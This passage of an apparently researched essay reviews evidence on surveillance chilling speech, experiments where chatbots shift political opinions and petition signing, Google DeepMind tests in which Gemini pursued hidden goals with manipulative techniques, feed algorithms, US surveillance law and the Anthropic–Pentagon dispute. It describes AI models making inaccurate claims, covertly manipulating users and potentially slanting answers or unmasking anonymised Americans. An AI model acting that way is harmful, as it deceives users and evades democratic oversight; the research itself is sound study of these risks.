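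The technology is weakest in minority languages. In *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez tested models that still wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, although Chinese law has long banned such speech. Companies earn little from languages with so few speakers, so the state is paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan and others. Language models may therefore have had the most trouble understanding some of the people the government most wants to watch, but that protection is unlikely to last.

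### What people stop reading and saying

Counting deleted posts captures only part of the effect on speech, because nobody can count the posts that people chose not to write. Researchers instead look for sudden changes in behaviour when people learn that they may be watched.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles before and after the Snowden disclosures about US government surveillance in June 2013. The articles covered subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, which Penney chose from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

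Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, so this looks like a chilling effect. But page views can't show who stopped reading or whether they found the information elsewhere, and interest in terrorism also follows the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. After June 2013, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

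In a 2016 experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 Americans a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. The reminder had the most effect on people who considered such monitoring justified, making them less willing to give their opinion when they thought most others disagreed. Surveillance may therefore do the most to silence people who hold minority views and people who don't object to being monitored.

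In one experiment by Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly watched them. Those under AI monitoring produced fewer ideas, but more than 30% of them criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those watched by a person. AI surveillance seems to have both inhibited and annoyed them. However, they risked nothing by complaining. A dissident who feared punishment might be just as inhibited but not criticise the surveillance.

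### Whether anyone changes their mind

Chinese citizens report unusually high support for government surveillance, and Guo found that messages from the government can increase it. Support rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale among people who read that cameras help to care for children and the elderly. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, however, Chen and Zhan (2025) found in two experiments with more than 2,000 respondents that telling people the state intended to monitor everyone and repress particular targets reduced their support, especially for intrusive measures such as monitoring phone use.

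Both results show a message changing people's opinions about surveillance. They don't show that being watched makes people agree with their government. Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions because they wondered who would see their answers. Autocrats face the same problem when they try to learn what citizens think.

Long-term surveillance can also make people less trusting. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring parts of East Germany that had different numbers of Stasi informers. Years after reunification, people in the more heavily watched areas still trusted one another and their institutions less, and were less likely to vote. The Stasi had not made them loyal, since the East German state collapsed in 1990. But people who don't trust their neighbours are harder to organise, so surveillance could still weaken opposition for a generation.

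### From China to democracies

Much of the Wikipedia and Google evidence comes from democracies, where people became more careful about what they looked up even though they had free courts, a free press, and no reason to expect punishment for reading. But someone who avoids an article about car bombs may still vote against the government or join a march, so these studies do not show that surveillance weakens political opposition in a democracy.

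The findings on protest are harder to apply outside China. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese cities, which all had the same ruling party and censorship, and no independent courts. Facial recognition only identifies people. In China, police can then visit them at home, warn them or detain them, and no newspaper will investigate. Where organisers can sue the police and publicise what happened, the same software would probably prevent fewer protests, and its use might provoke some.

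How well these rights protect people also depends on who they are. A citizen whom a camera recognises at a lawful march in the United States has little to fear from the courts, but a foreign student at the same march could lose their visa, because the State Department reviews students' posts. The danger that student faces from being identified is closer to what a protester faces in Shanghai. A study of the whole population could easily miss the effect on such students.

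## Can AI change a population's opinions, and for how long?

Surveillance can frighten people into silence, but there is little evidence that it changes what they believe. Chatbots do change beliefs, at least in experiments. Since late 2024, researchers have had tens of thousands of people discuss politics with AI models that argue for one side, and have compared the participants' opinions before and after.

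Most of these experiments use a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A woman who rates a higher minimum wage at 44 before the conversation and 54 afterwards has moved 10 points, from opposing it to supporting it. A man who goes from 70 to 80 has moved just as far, but he already supported it. An average shift of 10 points therefore doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. A control group, which has no persuasive conversation, shows how much opinions would have moved anyway.

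### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these projects involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told each model which side to argue for and let people talk to it for up to ten turns. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written.

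Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because of how OpenAI had refined the newer one after its basic training.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive by training a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download by 2.3 points on average. One model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A government or company with the best models would therefore have some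 advantage, but a small group could be nearly as persuasive.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to ask sympathetic questions and listen as some door-to-door canvassers do, worked worse than giving it no advice on how to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

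However, many of the claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of them, mostly with AI, and rated 81% as accurate. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

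The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors may be a side effect of a model fitting as many claims as it can into a conversation. Most of the effect therefore looks like persuasion by argument, but anyone who changed their mind because of a false claim was still misled, even if nobody intended it.

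Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same fact-based instructions in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive but nearly halved the persuasive effect of OpenAI's GPT-5. A chatbot that avoids statistics is therefore not necessarily harmless.

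Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a real campaign video advertisement on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college fees. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may come from how long people spent on the subject.

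### Personal details add surprisingly little

In the hospital example, the assistant uses what it knows about a woman's mother to word its arguments. Experiments have found only a weak connection between surveillance and influence, although the two are supposed to reinforce each other in cases like this. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's opinion and their reasons for it. Other models also learned from nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, and no version increased it by more than one point.

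*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion. In one of its experiments, people rated messages matching their political ideology as more persuasive and offered slightly more money to politicians who used them. But people may call a message persuasive because they already agree with it, so ratings are weaker evidence than a measured change of opinion.

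None of these experiments gave the AI anything like a year of someone's private conversations. If those conversations revealed that a man was afraid of losing his house, a model might find arguments that it wouldn't find from his age and party alone. The small gains so far make it unreasonable to assume that this information would be decisive, but they don't rule out a larger effect.

Surveillance may be more useful for deciding whom to talk to than for personalising what to say. In the same 2025 experiments, the average chatbot moved people who initially disagreed with it by 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. That difference of nearly 6 points is more than ten times the gain from personalisation. This is partly because people who already agree have less room to move, but an operator with limited access to people's attention would still benefit from knowing who disagrees.

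### Candidates and votes

People's opinions of candidates are harder to change than their opinions of policies. In an experiment reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Preferences moved by 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in Nature. The shift reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer voters had firm opinions about it.

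David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the shift on candidates was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The effects were larger for Canada's 2025 election, where support for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, rose by 7.2 points among participants who talked to a chatbot that supported him. When the researchers told that chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the gain fell to 2.5 points.

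In the American experiment, the chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted more likely to say they would vote. Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters can both change an election result, so a study that measures only changes of mind will miss some of the effect. But the experiment relied on survey answers, and nobody checked whether the participants voted as they said they would.

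Some of the clearest evidence on open persuasion comes from a study reported by Nature Asia (2025), in which participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers had told the chatbots to be respectful and use facts, but this didn't guarantee accuracy. In several countries and with several models, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported the other side.

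The American result suggests that to switch one vote in 200, enough to swing a close election, an operator would have to reach nearly a quarter of all voters shortly before election day. This rough estimate assumes that no rival campaign reaches the same voters and that the 2.1-point gain came entirely from people who would otherwise have voted for the opponent. If some of the gain came from undecided people, the operator would need to reach even more voters.

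### AI against expert humans

A chatbot that was only as persuasive as a good canvasser could still matter, because an operator can run millions of copies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could be more persuasive than that, in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. The people being persuaded weren't told whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

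The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, and it beat professional canvassers, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations, by 5.9 points. Of people who initially opposed the position they were assigned, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

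Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool, which showed them how AI would have answered at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters wrote longer messages and used more facts, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. People also thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less, but their sense of being understood fell by only about half as much.

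AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from how much it can say rather than from unusual insight into people. A human debater can't write 300 words while someone waits, but might do better face to face, where text length matters less. The experiments also didn't compare AI with someone people already trust, such as a friend or a family doctor.

The experiments also challenge the sceptics' view that people check what strangers tell them. People whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People may still judge claims well on subjects they know, but most people in these experiments apparently couldn't check a rapid stream of factual claims about public policy.

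### How long the effect lasts

Most, but not all, of the effect fades. Four of the follow-ups below measured the same people's opinions again, and the last gave people a new chance to donate to charity.

| Who did the persuading, and on what | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
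| Several AI models on UK policies | Usually about 10 months | About 14% |
| Human persuaders on UK policies | Usually about 10 months | Too small to detect |
| AI on donations to Save the Children | About 4.5 months | Too small to detect |

The ten-month figures come from the debater experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero. The researchers registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, so its results deserve a little more caution.

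Most of the fading probably happens early. If the effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months would have left about 83% of it after the first month. The one-month studies found that only about 40% or less remained. The experiments and models differed, but together the results suggest that people forget or reconsider most of what they heard within weeks, and that a small remainder then fades slowly.

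An effect of 1.9 points ten months after a single conversation of about 14 minutes is still remarkable. Participants were probably not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, because few would remember after ten months which answer that was. However, one conversation does not convert people permanently. An operator who wanted a lasting change would have to keep talking to them, and no experiment has yet tested whether repeated conversations add to the effect, restore it to its original size, or start to annoy people.

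### Getting people to act

An operator may not need to change anyone's mind if it can get people who already agree with it to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

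A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike the shifts on an agreement scale, these figures are percentages of people, so about 20 of every 100 people who talked to the AI in the second experiment signed but would not have otherwise.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Neither showed a significant correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how much it increased signing. In the second, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Signing rose most, by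 23.7 points, when the model could combine all the strategies.

A person's opinions may still affect what they sign. The correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individuals, and with so few versions only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Among individuals, opinions changed mostly in people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. This makes sense, because people who have long opposed nuclear weapons don't need another argument against them but may need to be asked to sign.

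Mobilising supporters is an ordinary part of democracy, and most of the strategies were familiar campaign methods. Some came closer to manipulation, such as asking people to imagine how much they would regret not signing. The study didn't measure whether people felt tricked or later regretted signing, so it can't distinguish mobilisation from manipulation. It also can't show that AI could get people to do something that involves sacrifice, such as going on strike.

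The last of the debater experiments found a similar result for charity donations. AI and professional canvassers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. This fading is a problem for an operator who wants permanent support, but not for one who needs a signature or a vote on a particular day.

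### Does manipulation work better than argument?

Most of these experiments mixed honest arguments with errors and emotional appeals. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to find out what manipulation adds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements.

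About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy or put more money in a risky fund. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, false promises and making people doubt their own perception. In the other, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

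On public policy, the first version used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed more opinions than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two versions.

Results on the other subjects were more mixed. The manipulative version was better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments, but not at reversing them. On health supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than either the cards or the other version. But AI was least effective overall on health, where participants found it repetitive.

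Results also varied by technique. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups. A model may use guilt only when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that guilt backfires.

A model that argues for one side of a political question, then, may not need the techniques that people usually associate with manipulation. That doesn't make the result innocent, because the studies hid the model's goal from participants in both versions. To measure the effect of hiding it, researchers would have to tell some participants about the goal and leave the conversation otherwise unchanged.

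People in India also responded significantly differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Most of the other large experiments took place in Britain and North America, so their figures may be poor estimates for the rest of the world. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary of the research, adds that what people do in a controlled study does not necessarily predict what they will do elsewhere.

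### Influence without a conversation

A social media feed can influence people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, without arguing with them, by changing which posts they see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the normal algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the experiment.

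About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. When the researchers switched these people to the algorithmic feed, their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Negative views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

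Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had been using it kept the same opinions after seven weeks without it. This matches the result of a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which academics ran in cooperation with Meta. According to Gauthier and colleagues, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

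A possible explanation is that the algorithm had already influenced users before it was switched off. On X, the algorithm favoured conservative posts and showed more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who were new to it started following conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. If this is right, the Meta study shows that switching off an algorithm doesn't undo its influence, but it is weak evidence on whether the algorithm had any influence to begin with.

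The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed and may have reacted differently from others. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, so most of the change was among Republicans and independents. The result may not apply to other platforms or to X today, because X is more political than most platforms and its algorithm may have changed since 2023. The Meta result could simply mean that Facebook's algorithm had less political effect than X's.

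The experiment can't show whether the feed persuaded or manipulated its users. The algorithm favoured posts that got many likes and comments, which a post can get by being informative or by making people angry. Any political effect may have been unintended. But users couldn't see which news stories the algorithm had pushed down, so they couldn't allow for its selection.

Writing assistants can influence people in ways that are even harder to notice. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from a model that the researchers had set to favour one side when suggesting how to continue their sentences. The suggestions influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments on other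 political issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that most participants did not notice the bias, and that warning them about it did not remove the effect.

These results are closer to manipulation than those of the debater experiments, because people who accept an AI's suggested ending to a sentence may think the idea was their own, while people who argue with a chatbot know that it is making a case. The results are also closer to how an embedded AI system would work, since the user only asks for help with an email and doesn't have to agree to a political discussion. It is less clear whether the influence outlasts the survey.

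### From volunteers to a population

To move a population's average opinion, an operator has to reach people as well as persuade them. Suppose an AI campaign reaches 10% of a country's adults, and its effect on them is the same as in the debater experiments. If each has one conversation, and only the effect that remains about ten months later counts, the average opinion across the whole country moves by

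0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points.

If contact is so frequent that the full effect never fades, it moves by

0.10 × 12.9 = 1.29 points.

Monthly contact would fall in between. If about 40% of the effect survives each month and the next conversation restores the rest, the effect on each person would swing between roughly 5 and 12.9 points, or 0.5 to 1.29 points across the country.

The calculation assumes that the people reached are typical, that they don't influence anyone else, that nobody argues the other side, and that repeated conversations restore the original effect without adding to it. If effects build up, the total could exceed 1.29. If people get bored or suspicious, even frequent contact might achieve much less. The lower figure is also uncertain, since the margin of error on the lasting effect gives a range of 0.04 to 0.33 points.

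These are points on a scale of agreement, so a shift of 1.29 doesn't mean that 1.29% of voters change sides. A small average shift could still decide a close referendum if many people were near the middle, but it would have almost no effect on the result if most had firm opinions.

The assumption about typical people probably overstates what a campaign could achieve. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical conversation of 14 minutes. A real campaign has to get the attention of people who are busy or would rather do something else, and most people would probably ignore the first message. Those who agree to a long political conversation with an AI may also be unusually open to changing their minds.

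In an election, an opposing campaign's chatbot might also cancel out much of the effect. The experiments did not test this, since people in the control groups talked about something neutral and nobody who had heard the AI's case then heard an equally good reply.

In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public, including voters, and mention a company's case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They also note that campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle. But a voter who deletes a text has not had a conversation like those of paid study participants. The number of people who reply and keep talking is therefore far more useful for estimating influence than the number of messages or fake accounts.

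An assistant that people already use wouldn't have to win their attention this way. If one assistant reached 60% of adults, the same calculation would give an average shift of 1.1 to 7.7 points. The higher figure would require political conversations as intense as those in the experiments, all slanted the same way and repeated before the effect faded. Users or journalists might well notice that. A slight slant in ordinary answers would be harder to notice but would probably have a smaller effect each time. Whether those small effects accumulate matters more for this scenario than whether AI can win another debate, and following people through a year of such answers would show whether they do.

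## Do courts, legislatures and companies still set limits?

An AI assistant could slant its answers for a year only if nobody noticed, or if those who noticed couldn't make its operator stop. Surveillance programmes depend on the same conditions. Democratic oversight consists of the powers to see what a system does, challenge it and stop it, and some of these powers can exist without the others. For example, newspapers may expose a camera network that no law forbids, or a judge may rule on a programme the public has never heard of.

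### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended the warrant requirement to much shorter periods, because the record of even one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

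Government agencies interpret these rulings as covering data they demand, not data they buy. Investigators who want to know whose phones were at a rally need a judge's approval to get that information from the phone company. But if a weather app recorded the same phones and sold the data to a broker, investigators can buy it from the broker instead.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes the military's purchases of commercial data. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, although the data covers huge numbers of people with no connection to any crime.

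Government agencies that buy personal data can arrest people or refuse them visas, which advertisers can't do. Defenders of the purchases can point out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same data, so a ban would handicap only the agencies that protect Americans. A ban would also slow investigators looking for a foreign agent. Restricting the sale itself would be a better way to deal with foreign buyers.

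In 2024 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate never took it up, and for now the main limits are the agencies' own rules. A 2024 framework calls for extra protection of "sensitive" purchased data but, as Just Security notes, lets each agency decide which data is sensitive. People whose records an agency has bought can hardly challenge the purchase, because nobody tells them about it.

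### Section 702 and the search for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from American companies without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes how the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted rules each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, could approve the rules for up to a year or order changes. The judges never chose the targets, who numbered 349,823 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

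When a target in Karachi emails someone in Ohio, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can search the data for that person's name without a warrant. Congress has argued about these searches for almost two decades.

The security case is substantial. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. In KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argues against requiring a second permission to use information the government already holds, particularly in cases of terrorism or espionage. CSIS's *Section 702* compares searching this information to the FBI getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate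 event under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. However, US law generally requires investigators of non-tax crimes to get a judge's order before seeing tax returns, which weakens the comparison.

Critics reply that the government would have needed a warrant to read the Ohioan's email directly. They also point out that the FBI has searched for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that searches for Americans generally require a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case went to appeal. A proposal to write that requirement into law failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

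Congress did tighten the FBI's procedures that year. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, counts 119,383 FBI searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure was 34% higher than in 2024 but 94% lower than in 2022.

A secret ruling makes these figures hard to trust. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to a tool that let analysts run a broad search and then filter the results to one American's messages, without the approval and written justification required to search for that person directly. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court considered this filtering to be a search. Eight days later, the government published a compliance rate of 98.9%, which would mean that about 80 of the searches in 2025 broke the rules.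 But Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the official count left out searches made with the filters.

The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. By 27 October it had published neither, and two Democratic senators accused the administration of hiding the ruling to help get Section 702 renewed.

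### A law that lapsed while collection continued

Congress has failed for now to renew Section 702, which expired on 12 June 2026. In April it passed a ten-day extension while it argued over reforms. On 29 April the House approved a version lasting until 2029, with criminal penalties for misuse but no warrant requirement. The Senate instead sent back a 45-day extension, which Congress passed the next day. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the longer version, and on 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. Democrats had refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing official and Trump loyalist, was acting intelligence director.

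Collection continued because the law keeps existing authorisations in force until they expire on 17 March 2027. In November Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

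Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. More than 25 civil society groups oppose attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would prevent a separate vote on warrants. Renewal was still undecided in late November.

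Congress can therefore stop the programme, but only after a nine-month delay. If the authorisation expires, agencies will generally need an individual court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They may also look for other legal grounds for surveillance. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Executive Order 12333 already permits bulk collection overseas without court supervision. The National Security Agency once used it to record almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keep each recording for 30 days.

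### Rules written for people who type names

AI could also weaken the rules that remain. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* notes that the protections for Americans start when an analyst enters a name, email address or other identifier, which leaves a record. An analyst could instead ask a language model who is organising a protest, and the model could name an American without triggering those protections, because the analyst never entered an identifier.

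Intelligence reports normally replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst who wants the name has to request it and give a reason. An AI model might work out the name from the rest of the report, as models have done with anonymous accounts. Agencies also have to delete most unreviewed data after five years unless an official approves keeping it, but a model could write justifications for keeping data faster than officials could read them.

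This argument is about what AI makes possible and is not evidence of what the agencies have done. Any analysis by the surveillance court is secret. But the argument suggests that requiring a warrant for searches by name, which critics have sought for years, would miss some of the most important searches. The requirement would also protect only Americans, and not, for example, a Brazilian whose email is stored by an American company.

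### Thousands of cities, one camera network

Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, by contrast, escape oversight because no single government runs the network. Police usually don't need a warrant to search it. They argue that anyone on the street can read a number plate, and that the cameras find stolen cars, missing people and fleeing suspects. Flock logs each search and by default deletes the images after 30 days. But a month of images from across the country records far more than an officer on a street corner could. The Supreme Court based its decision in *Carpenter* on a similar difference between seeing someone pass and keeping a record of where they have been.

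In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the United States, including some in states where abortion was legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records later showed that deputies had also opened a death investigation. Reporters discovered the search because the officer had typed the reason into the log. If the officer had typed only "investigation", the search would probably have gone unnoticed.

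States and cities can resist surveillance. Illinois restricts the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement, and a state audit in August 2025 found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Evanston, a city near Chicago, then ended its contract. Flock took down most of the cameras but then put them back up, so the city had to send a legal demand and cover them with bags. Canceling a contract removes only that city's cameras, and residents still pass the ones in the next town, whose council they don't elect.

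### When a company refuses

Companies can also set limits by refusing to sell. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which began using its Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

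The Pentagon refused both. Its chief technology officer said that law and policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, so no further restriction was needed. But the Pentagon does not count the use of purchased data as mass surveillance, so that assurance covers less than it seems to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point, warning that AI could assemble purchased records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

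In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that openly enforcing a contract's terms did not qualify. The court also held that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

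On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who might manipulate how a product works, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that motives were irrelevant. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. It argued in its petition, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), when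 the appeals ruling still stood.

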